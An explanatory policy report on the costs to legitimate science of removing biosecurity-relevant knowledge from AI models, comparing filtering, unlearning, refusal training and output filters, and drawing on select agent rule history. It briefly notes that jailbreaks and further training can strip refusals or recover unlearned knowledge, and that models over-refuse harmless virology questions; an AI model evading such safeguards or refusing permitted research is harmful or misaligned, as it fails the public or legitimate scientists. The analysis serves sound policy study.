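# What removing biosecurity-relevant knowledge from AI models costs legitimate science

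## What it means to remove knowledge from an AI model

Removing knowledge from an AI model means making the model unable to supply it. Developers can delete documents from the training data before training, or alter a finished model so that it loses something it has learned. In biology, the target is information that could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Vaccine developers, diagnostic laboratories and outbreak investigators rely on much of the same information, so removing it can hinder their work, though it may also improve security. Some researchers and policymakers want removal to become widespread or compulsory. A legal requirement to remove knowledge, or removal mandate, would be new, so anyone estimating its effect on science has to rely on experiments on models and the history of older biosecurity controls.

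A virologist updating a vaccine might ask a model which changes in a virus's surface protein would let it escape the antibodies the current vaccine produces, and how a laboratory would test for those changes. She could use the answer to choose which variants the next vaccine has to cover. Someone who wanted a virus that vaccinated people could not resist would ask for the same information, perhaps in the same words.

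Developers already face this problem with real users. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed five cases of use that could have supported the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that in two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances a pathogen in the laboratory to study it. Anthropic conceded that intent is hard to determine. The people involved were "working scientists", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

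### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). The numbers start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually follows, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely. In symbols, training lowers the loss

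L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole training text. Nobody enters facts about viruses by hand. Good predictions of the next word in a virology paper depend on some virology, and after enough papers the parameters come to encode it.

When a laboratory method appears in a review article, a thesis and forty methods sections, a model trained on them stores it across many parameters that also hold other knowledge, so a developer cannot delete it like a file. A capable model can also reconstruct a missing fact from related ones. If it has learned general cell culture, protein chemistry and the biology of a pathogen's harmless relative, it may be able to work out much of a method it never saw.

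### Four ways of withholding it

Data filtering is applied earliest, before the model is trained. The developer runs a keyword list or an automated classifier over the training data and removes the documents it flags. The resulting model lacks the knowledge, except for what the filter missed or the model can infer. Because a filter discards whole documents, it also removes permitted material, such as the ordinary immunology in a paper on a dangerous virus. A spillover loss is any drop in ability on permitted subjects that results from removing a forbidden one. Filtering keeps the knowledge only out of the model's parameters, so the model can still work from the text directly if it has a search tool or the user pastes the missing paper into the question.

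Unlearning starts from a finished model. In a simple version the developer assembles a "forget" set of dangerous text and a "retain" set of ordinary text, then trains further to lower

L(retain) − λ · L(forget),

which keeps predictions good on the ordinary text while making them worse on the dangerous text. The number λ sets how hard to push. Other methods scramble the model's internal signals whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Whether the knowledge has really gone is often unclear. An unlearned model can look ignorant in a test and then recover much of the lost material after a little more training, which suggests that some of it was still there.

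Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. The developer trains the model on sample conversations in which dangerous questions are declined. Users look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get around the refusals, and anyone who can train the model further can undo the refusal training.

Filters on questions and answers sit outside the model. A separate classifier scores the question, the answer or both, and stops the exchange when the score is too high. The virologist may get a mistaken refusal, meaning the refusal of a question that the developer's own policy allows. But the developer can also switch the filter off for her account only. This arrangement is called verified access because the developer gives restricted capabilities only to users whose identity, institution and purpose someone has checked. Anthropic similarly wrote in its September assessment that safeguards on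 this kind of content would need "account and institutional signals". It also found that users linked to states of concern routinely evaded its access controls.

| Method | State of the knowledge | Can one user have it and another not? | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Absent, apart from missed documents and inference | Only with a second model trained on the withheld data | The gap lasts until someone trains the data back in |
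| Unlearning | Weakened or absent, often partly recoverable | Yes, if the developer keeps the original model and restricts it | Further training can restore much of it |
| Refusal training | Present but blocked | Yes, with a separate version or a trusted instruction | Further training strips the refusals cheaply |
| Filters on questions and answers | Present but blocked | Yes, account by account | Users can run the model without the filters |

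Only data filtering and unlearning count as knowledge removal. Refusal training and outside filters leave the knowledge in the model and make the system refuse requests. Under a law requiring effective safeguards, a developer could keep one knowledgeable model and decide who gets full access to it. If the law required removal instead, virologists would lose the knowledge along with attackers, unless the law also let the developer maintain a second, unrestricted model for legitimate researchers.

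### Open weights and models of DNA

The last column of the table depends on who holds the model's parameters, or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where users send their questions, and controls every safeguard. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The download doesn't include the developer's outside filters, and a determined user can undo refusal training, so the case for removing knowledge is strongest for these models. But Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* pointed out in February 2026 that a third party can still train an open-weight model on the deleted data if the data remain on the web.

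That article was mainly about biological foundation models, which train on protein or genome sequences rather than mainly on text. Many use designs close to those of language models, with the letters of DNA in place of words. A general language model can explain a protocol or troubleshoot a failed experiment, while a biological foundation model can propose a new sequence or predict what a mutation will do. Bettelheim and Owens write that in August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus not seen in nature. The Congressional Research Service stresses that someone has to synthesize and test such sequences before anyone knows whether they work.

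Refusal training does little to safeguard a model whose inputs and outputs are genetic sequences, because the model receives no plain-language requests that it could be trained to decline. Filtering the training data is therefore the natural safeguard, and several developers have done this voluntarily. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from the training data for its genome model Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale filtered viral sequences from the data for the open version of its protein model ESM3, and OpenAI filtered hazardous chemical and biological text from the data for its open-weight language models, gpt-oss.

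More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would control access to some biological data, Axios reported. They are most concerned about datasets that link a virus's genetics to traits such as transmissibility or immune evasion. Most biological data would stay open, and legitimate researchers, including virologists, could still get access to the rest. The framework would make it harder to restore the missing knowledge to filtered models, but it would not by itself require developers to remove anything from a model.

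### What the law requires in December 2026

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require developers to remove biological knowledge from their models. Existing rules and the main proposals in Congress call for risk assessment, mitigation, disclosure and testing, and mostly let developers choose how to mitigate risks.

The US Congress has enacted no broad federal regulation of AI, in biology or elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service. A July 2026 federal biosecurity policy on high-risk life-science research covers plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that began as a computer design. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing biological models, unless an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, is involved. A November 2026 federal biosecurity policy on DNA synthesis requires recipients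 of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check both customers and sequences. Its duties fall on the suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a January 2026 bill that would also require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders.

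The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models before release for national security risks, including biosecurity, under voluntary agreements (summarized by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the next month. The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on developers, since Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

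That bill is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three serious proposals on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe no duty to delete knowledge in any of them. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, lists nine things that a developer's published safety framework must explain, including its risk thresholds, use of outside assessors and cybersecurity. Filtering training data is not on the list, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in similar form.

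The SAFE AI Act is the most likely of the three to lead to a removal requirement. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it in terms of safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency and emergency powers. But models would also have to meet government safety standards, and CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". The sponsors intend those limits to address the speed of AI progress, but training data are also an input, and a regulator might try to write a filtering rule under either the safety standards or the input limits. It is unclear whether the final text would allow this.

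Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that an earlier Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would have required developers to hand over training data on request for government evaluation. That would have let officials see what a developer had filtered without telling the developer what to filter. California's SB 53, which is already law, requires less. Large developers must publish their frameworks and risk assessments and report major incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough.

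The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, gives the details. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to what the Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Measure 5.1 of that chapter commits signatories to "appropriate" safety mitigations, and the first example it lists is "filtering and cleaning training data". The list also includes filtering inputs and outputs, training models to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The Code's example of data to filter is data that might teach a model to misreport its own reasoning, which is unrelated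 to biology.

A signatory can therefore comply without removing any knowledge, though perhaps not in every case. The same measure requires mitigations to be robust against jailbreaks and further training by an adversary, given how the developer releases the model. For a dangerous open-weight model, refusals and outside filters would have trouble meeting that requirement. The developer might have to remove the knowledge or keep the weights private, though the Code also lists delaying their publication as an acceptable mitigation.

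The United Kingdom appears to have no statute aimed at frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them with the developers' cooperation but has no statutory power to order a developer to remove knowledge from a model.

### Materials, experiments, exchange and knowledge

Governments have restricted biology for security reasons before, and most of the evidence on how such restrictions burden science comes from three sets of American rules. The select agent rules require laboratories to register with the federal government before they possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins. Other policies require funders and institutions to review dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Export controls restrict shipments of equipment and biological samples across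 borders and the release of controlled technology to foreigners.

Published knowledge mostly stayed open under all of the older regimes. A microbiologist who wasn't registered to hold the anthrax bacterium could still read the literature on it. DURC review could change an experiment and occasionally led to a dispute over a manuscript, but it did not withdraw papers already in print. US export rules exempt published information and most fundamental research. A removal mandate would take some of that open literature out of a model while leaving the papers themselves available. The older regimes can show how scientists respond to vague definitions, paperwork and delay, but they can't directly show what happens when researchers can still read a paper but its contents have been removed from their most useful tool for working with it.

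## Choosing what counts as dangerous, and how much science it touches

A removal mandate has to define the knowledge it removes, and how much it hinders science depends heavily on that definition. Legislators could name pathogens, as the select agent rules do, or describe kinds of knowledge, such as how to make any virus spread more easily. They could also describe kinds of data, such as measurements that link a virus's mutations to its ability to infect human cells. These definitions overlap only partly. For example, a history of the 2001 anthrax letters names a select agent but may contain nothing about how to grow it.

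### Lists of pathogens

A list is the easiest definition to apply, because governments already maintain lists and a developer can search training data for the names. But much of the dangerous knowledge isn't tied to a listed organism. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 biology questions for testing which requests AI models refuse. Fifteen specialists wrote the questions for SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. They thought models should refuse to answer 398 of them for the general public, but only 174 of those concern an agent on the US list or on the Australia Group's list, which many countries use for export controls. The share is lower in the most dangerous category, at 82 of 249. Many of the other questions are about methods that work on a range of organisms, or about getting around safeguards such as the screening of DNA orders.

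These shares reflect what the specialists chose to write, so they don't show how often real users ask such things. They suggest that a rule based only on a list would miss a lot of what worries biosecurity experts. It would also catch harmless text that mentions a listed organism.

### Kinds of knowledge

Biosecurity policy has long used definitions based on knowledge. In the 2000s the idea of "experiments of concern" spread internationally, and in 2005 several British funders began reviewing grant applications for potential misuse. But *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* (2014) found little public explanation of how reviewers could make, or were making, these assessments.

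BioTIER is a more detailed attempt. Marshall and colleagues sort biology into three sets according to the risk of misuse:

- Catastrophe avoidance (249 questions) covers topics such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, producing them at scale and evading biosecurity controls. It also covers how viruses enter cells and escape immunity.
- Biomedical DURC (149 questions) covers general methods for engineering viruses, isolating pathogens from environmental samples, and growing a virus through many generations to see how it adapts.
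- Related biology (144 questions) covers ordinary subjects such as immunology and biochemistry, plus ten themes that the authors call "close-to-boundary", including basic virology, vaccines and epidemiology.

One proposal is to remove only the catastrophe avoidance material from training data, while giving verified scientists access to the biomedical dual-use research of concern (DURC) material and everyone access to related biology.

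Marshall and colleagues describe the material to be removed as a tiny fraction of biology, but they don't measure it, and some of its themes reach well into normal research. The catastrophe avoidance set explicitly includes the prediction of escape mutations, so it covers the virologist who wants to know which mutations would let a virus escape her vaccine. A general question about how vaccines work would fall under related biology, but it would be less useful to her because it is less specific. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a gradient and that deciding which side a question falls on takes subjective judgment.

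### Kinds of data

Definitions based on data suit biological foundation models best. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best guess and leave out viral data. The main proposal for filling this gap, which Pannu co-wrote, is *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). It divides biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with controls that tighten as the level rises.

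| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | The vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Genome and protein sequences, protein structures |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Host-range measurements, comparisons of how well diagnostics detect variants |
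| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses transmissible, virulent, or resistant to immunity and medicines | Sequences labeled with their effects, results from animal studies |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, virulent or immune-evasive than known natural strains | Measurements on variants with enhanced properties |

All the restricted levels concern viruses. As the levels are worded, data on the anthrax bacterium would be in BDL-0, although the bacterium is a select agent and BioTIER includes questions about it. BDL-1 is broad enough to include the genome of a virus that infects only tomatoes.

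The framework assumes that measurements of what a virus does matter more to what a model learns than the virus's sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this because transmissibility and virulence are hard to predict from a genome, but they note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences only. If models can generalize well enough from sequences, they say, they would have to revise the framework. That could mean stricter controls on ordinary viral sequences, which many more researchers use.

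The proposal also covers only newly created data. A removal mandate for language models would apply largely to text that has been public for years, so we couldn't infer how much text it would remove even from a good estimate of how much data the BDLs restrict.

### Four attempts to measure the share

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026), Sharma, Singh and colleagues looked for dual-use content in 52,713 preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They first searched titles and abstracts for the names of pathogens and toxins, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered types of DURC, three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), and five of their own covered sensitive technical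 detail. They ran the scoring three times and flagged any preprint that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints, or 23.2%. Of these, 114 met a DURC criterion, 142 a PEPP criterion and 53 a technical-detail criterion, with some meeting more than one. All 1,000 had already matched the keyword search, so this rate doesn't apply to biology as a whole. If GPT-4.1 flagged the remaining 1,361 at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or roughly 1% of the original collection. Counting only the DURC flags would give about half that.

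Even 1% is not an estimate of how many preprints are dangerous, because research can meet one of the PEPP criteria just by involving a pathogen that could spread widely among people. A study of a COVID treatment might qualify. The scores also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the screened preprints an average of 1.16 across all criteria, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. No large-scale check by human experts has shown which model's scores are more accurate.

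Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that their study maps what information is available, without measuring whether anyone could use it to cause harm, and that it ignores the technical and regulatory barriers to misuse. They did not read the full papers, where most of the sensitive detail would be. They also say they are not arguing that the flagged preprints are dangerous or that restricting open science is the answer. But they suggest using their method to choose what to filter from training data. One preprint they flagged investigates how bat coronaviruses spill over into new hosts, and they call such research a legitimate public health goal.

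The estimate that about 1% of biological data would need controls has a much weaker basis. It comes from *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in which the host asked Pannu whether BDL-0 would contain 99% of the data. Pannu called this "a pretty good guess" but said there were no numbers to base it on, because nobody comprehensively tracks these datasets. Pannu also guessed that the two highest levels would affect dozens of laboratories or fewer, but said little is known about private ones.

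The largest figure comes from a filter used in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on filtered text to see whether the models would stay ignorant of knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on such subjects, then discarded every document containing at least two of the terms. This blocklist removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. EleutherAI, in a post about the work also titled *Deep Ignorance*, rounds this to about 10% and expects better filters to remove far less.

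The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. A random sample of 100 blocklist terms includes "memory b cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that molecular biology laboratories use routinely. The researchers also built a two-stage filter, in which a classifier reviewed whatever the blocklist caught. With the classifier's threshold set at 0.5, this filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage. In nearly nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist removed, then, the classifier found no passage that it scored as more likely than not to be dangerous. With a much lower threshold, the two-stage filter discarded an article about a canceled basketball tournament and another about oil prices, both of which mentioned COVID.

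Counts of dual-use research can be low when they depend on people noticing it. In a survey of life-science journals described in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012), 5.8% of the 155 that responded, or about nine, had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled such a manuscript without having heard the term "dual use".

These percentages have different denominators. Sharma and colleagues counted biology preprints, Pannu guessed at the volume of all biological data, O'Brien and colleagues counted documents in a mostly general collection of web text, and the survey counted journals. Two of the figures are near 1% by coincidence. The volume of data is a particularly poor guide to the effect on scientists, because human genomes and microscope images take up enormous amounts of storage. A rule could leave 99% of biological data alone and still cover most of what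 a virologist uses.

The Deep Ignorance figure probably understates the effect on biology, since most web pages are not about biology. In the final stage of training, academic papers made up about a third of the documents but the vast majority of those the filters removed. To estimate how much a mandate would harm legitimate science, one would want to know what share of each field's literature a filter removes, but none of these sources reports that.

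### Why an accurate filter can remove mostly legitimate work

Dangerous documents are rare, so a filter with a low error rate can still make most of its removals by mistake. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a collection of a million are dangerous. A filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 dangerous documents, and

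0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980 legitimate ones.

That makes 20,930 removals, of which about 95% are legitimate documents. The filter also misses 50 dangerous ones. If the developer could cut the share of legitimate documents wrongly flagged to 0.1% without missing more dangerous ones, the filter would remove 999 legitimate documents along with the same 950 dangerous ones. About 51% of those 1,949 removals would still be mistakes.

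More generally, if p is the share of documents that are dangerous, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate documents that it wrongly flags, then the legitimate share of everything removed is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp].

When p is very small, f has to be even smaller before most removals are correct.

This is also why a filter's score on a test set may not carry over to real training data. On the broader of two test sets, 44% of the documents that the Deep Ignorance blocklist flagged were true targets. Targets made up about 36% of that set but are surely much rarer on the web, which would lower the percentage there. However, the harmless documents in the test were unusually hard to tell apart from the targets, which lowered the percentage on the test, so the 44% can't simply be adjusted for rarity.

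The mistakes also fall unevenly across science. If the million documents included 20,000 legitimate ones on infectious disease, and half of the 19,980 wrong flags landed on them, infectious disease research would lose 9,990 documents, about half its total, while the overall rate of wrong flags was still 2%. A legal limit on the average error rate would allow this loss.

### The fields nearest the boundary

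Virology is the most exposed field under all three definitions. Pathogen lists name many viruses, BioTIER's most dangerous set includes themes on how viruses enter cells and escape immunity, and the restricted BDLs contain only viral data. When Marshall and colleagues tested models that refused too many harmless questions, the mistakes clustered in the close-to-boundary themes.

Vaccine research is affected almost as much. Developers of weakened live vaccines need to anticipate immune escape and know which changes make a virus more or less harmful.

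Gene therapy may be a less obvious case. Many gene therapies use a modified virus, called a vector, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Researchers want vectors that reach particular tissues, avoid the patient's immune system and carry enough DNA. Someone trying to alter a dangerous virus might want to know much the same, and BioTIER's catastrophe avoidance set includes a theme on inserting genes into viruses that infect mammals. The sample of blocklist terms from Deep Ignorance contains several names for adeno-associated viruses, which are common gene therapy vectors. Someone building a filter from the select agent list would have had no reason to include those names.

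Developers of diagnostic tests need to know which parts of a pathogen's genome are likely to change, since a mutation in the part a test targets can make it miss an infection. The same information could help someone design a pathogen that tests don't detect, which is why BDL-2 includes data on how well diagnostics detect different variants.

Surveillance teams collect viruses from animals and try to judge which might infect people, so they work directly on host range and pandemic potential. Changes in host range were the most common DURC indicator in the bioRxiv study, followed by changes in the tissues a pathogen infects.

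Surveillance and diagnostics are most valuable during an outbreak, when a restriction would do the most damage. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the BDL restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. An archive could open its files the day the restrictions were lifted, but a model trained without the relevant papers would lack the knowledge until its developer trained it further. In the meantime, researchers could supply the papers along with their questions.

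## What the select agent rules did to research

Among older biosecurity controls, the US select agent rules offer the best chance of measuring harm to science. They took effect on known dates and apply to named organisms, so researchers have been able to compare work from before and after those dates, and work on regulated and unregulated organisms.

### From a mail order to a national registry

In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris bought three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Harris had trained in microbiology and was linked to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. He had faked a letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, no law at the time prohibited anyone from acquiring the bacterium. Police found the vials, unopened,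 in the glove compartment of his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

Congress passed a law the next year, and from April 1997 anyone who shipped or received one of 42 listed agents and toxins had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Laboratories that only kept what they already had did not have to register. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the anthrax bacterium. The CDC's list was probably incomplete because of this exemption.

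Two laws then made the regime much stricter. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred "restricted persons" from having select agents. This group includes people convicted of or indicted for serious crimes, users of illegal drugs, anyone who has been committed to a mental institution, and citizens of countries the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. The act also set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for knowingly possessing a biological agent of a kind or amount that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 extended the registration requirement, which had covered only transfers, to possession and use. It also required the Department of Agriculture to draw up its own list of animal and plant pathogens.

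For several years the same controls covered every agent on the list, although some were far more dangerous than others. A federal advisory board recommended in 2009 that the government shorten the list or divide it by risk. An executive order in July 2010 required dividing it by risk, and a federal panel picked 13 agents for a group with stricter controls, called Tier 1, including the anthrax and plague bacteria and the Ebola and smallpox viruses. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm, visitor screening, and checks on employees' suitability before and after they get access. The government added the suitability checks in response to the FBI's conclusion that the spores in the 2001 letters came from a federal laboratory.

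The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly, covered more than 400 facilities and about 13,000 approved people at the end of 2012, according to Morse. By the end of 2024 it had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people. Burdensome rules may have driven some laboratories out, but laboratories may also have left because a grant ended or the list of regulated agents changed. The three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

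### What a laboratory has to do

A university must register before its microbiologists can study the anthrax bacterium. It appoints a Responsible Official, who answers to the government for the university's compliance, and files a form that describes the building, the agents, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit, and the university receives a certificate only when it meets all the requirements. Registration usually lasts three years at most. Of the seven new registrations that the select agent program approved in 2024, one had been pending since 2019 and four since 2023. Some of the delay may have come from applicants who were still building or equipping their laboratories.

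A microbiologist needs a security risk assessment before she can work with select agents. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure. The university obtains a Justice Department number for her, and she sends the FBI a form and two sets of fingerprints. If the FBI finds nothing in its records that would make her a restricted person, she gets an approval valid for three years. In 2024 the select agent program granted 4,210 approvals and denied 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.

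Many institutions add their own checks, which can take much longer. Shurtleff and colleagues put medical and behavioral screening at one to two months or more, and background investigations at 3 to 24 months. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant in an interview for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that it took her about a month to get clearance for a maximum-containment laboratory in 1998. About a decade later, she said, newcomers needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-containment laboratory where they would train. However, the Army's security rules go beyond the select agent rules, so the select agent rules may not explain the whole delay.

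Once the work begins, the university has to keep an inventory of every stock in long-term storage. Jonsson, Cole and colleagues write in *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* (2013) that the Responsible Official or a deputy checks the records against the vials every quarter. Inspectors also return, and in 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

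The microbiologist may also need approval to change her plans. The program approved 960 amendments to registrations in 2024, of which 551 modified the stated objectives of existing work or the documents attached to them, and 126 added new objectives. A scientist who wants to follow up an unexpected result may therefore have to wait for a federal reviewer. She also needs authorization before sending a strain to a colleague at another institution. The program approved 231 such transfers in 2024, and laboratories completed 188.

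If a vial goes missing or someone is exposed, the laboratory has to report it immediately. The government can suspend or revoke a registration, seek civil fines or refer a case to the FBI. In 2024 it didn't suspend or revoke any registrations, but it notified the FBI of 14 matters for possible investigation.

### More papers, at a higher price

In 2010 M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how the laws of 2001 and 2002 affected research on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus. They compared the scientific literature from before and after the laws, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. Author lists showed how many people were in each field, when they entered and left, and which institutions worked together. The study also used federal databases of research funding and telephone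 interviews with scientists.

The field grew. According to Morse's summary of the results, the number of papers per year increased markedly, even after Dias and colleagues excluded papers the rules would not affect, such as review articles. New scientists entered research on the live pathogens, a result that held after adjusting for funding, and more institutions took part. In CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010), Casman said that some predicted harms did not occur. US scientists did not leave in large numbers, a few "gatekeeper" institutions did not come to dominate the field, and the Army collaborated much more than before.

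The record on international collaboration was mixed. Papers written jointly by US and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and less common for anthrax, although Grant reported a decline for both. The decline in anthrax research was among papers that did not require anyone to possess live, virulent bacteria, which suggests that the possession rules were not the main cause. In the interviews, most scientists said that collaboration had increased since 2002, but that restrictions on transfers and laboratory access had made it slower and more tedious.

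Dias and colleagues found two clear signs of harm, one of which was that authors left select agent research at a higher rate than before. This did not happen in the *Klebsiella* field. Morse suggests some of these authors may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. If so, the field's growth partly caused the turnover.

The other was a steep fall in the number of papers per million dollars of funding, from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. Dias and colleagues described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But the figure for *Klebsiella*, which the select agent rules don't cover, also fell, from 26 to 17.

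The control makes it possible to adjust for whatever was making microbiology in general more expensive. If a million dollars paid for *b* papers before 2002 and *a* papers afterward, the cost of a paper rose by a factor of *b*/*a*. Dividing the factor for a regulated pathogen by the factor for the control gives the net increase:

net increase = (*b*/*a* for the regulated pathogen) ÷ (*b*/*a* for *Klebsiella*).

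For anthrax this is (17/3) ÷ (26/17), or about 3.7.

| Organism | Cost per paper before 2002 | Cost per paper after 2002 | Increase | Net of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5-fold | |

The anthrax figure is approximate because it depends on a small rounded number. If the true average after 2002 was between 2.5 and 3.5 papers per million dollars, the net increase could be between about 3.2-fold and 4.4-fold.

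### How much of the increase came from the rules

Even the net figures overstate the rules' effect if something else made anthrax and Ebola research more expensive than *Klebsiella* research after 2002, and Morse argues that several things could have. He is not neutral, since he worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that devised the framework for the first rules, but his objections are reasonable.

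He points out that universities were requiring scientists to charge more of their salaries to research grants. The control should correct for most of this, because the same requirement would have applied to *Klebsiella* researchers. His other objections are harder to answer. Dias and colleagues did not account for the rising price of laboratory animals, including primates, or for the cost of doing animal studies in high-containment laboratories. They also did not consider whether the kind of research had changed.

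The kind of research done on select agents may well have changed a great deal. The government wanted vaccines and drugs against these pathogens. Developers can't test them by deliberately infecting people, so the Food and Drug Administration can license them on the basis of animal studies. Shurtleff and colleagues explain that these studies need more staff and documentation than basic research, and often compete with it for the same laboratory space. A million dollars spent on one large primate study might produce a usable vaccine but only one paper, which would count as a loss of efficiency when measured in papers per dollar.

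The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* reported that Congress authorized $1.5 to $1.75 billion for bioterrorism research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases in fiscal year 2003, roughly six times the $270 million of the year before. Laboratories can't hire people, train them and finish experiments that quickly. The institute also funded 15 new high-containment laboratories, and any construction money in the totals would have added dollars without adding papers for years.

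If funding for a pathogen increases sixfold and the number of papers doubles, papers per dollar fall to a third of their old level, even if the government has passed no new rules. The control, *Klebsiella*, can't correct for this because it was not part of the biodefense boom.

The same funding boom could also have hidden damage from the rules. The number of papers and authors rose while the government was spending heavily on the research, and without that extra money the field might have shrunk under the rules. The rise in papers is therefore weak evidence that the rules were harmless, and the fall in papers per dollar is weak evidence that they did great harm.

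For the cost of a paper, though, nearly all the missing factors would inflate the estimated effect of the rules, so I expect the true effect to be smaller than the net figures.

 

The gap between the two pathogens also needs explaining, because the same laws covered both. Anthrax was used in the 2001 attacks, so it may have attracted more of the new money. Ebola research already took place in maximum-containment laboratories, where extra security may have changed less.

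Neither multiplier applies to a mandate to remove knowledge from AI models. Scientists told Casman they were diverting research money to guards, security cameras and walls, none of which a laboratory would need for a filtered model.

### What researchers reported

Surveys provide more direct evidence that the rules took money and time from research, though they don't show how much. In a 2004 and 2005 Sandia National Laboratories survey of select agent researchers, cited by Morse, more than 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, at home or abroad, and about 40% said they had to pay for required security upgrades out of research funds. A 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank, found similar complaints about costs, bureaucracy, the tedium of counting samples and barriers to working with foreign laboratories. These percentages may understate the problem, because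 surveys of people working in a field can miss those who have already left.

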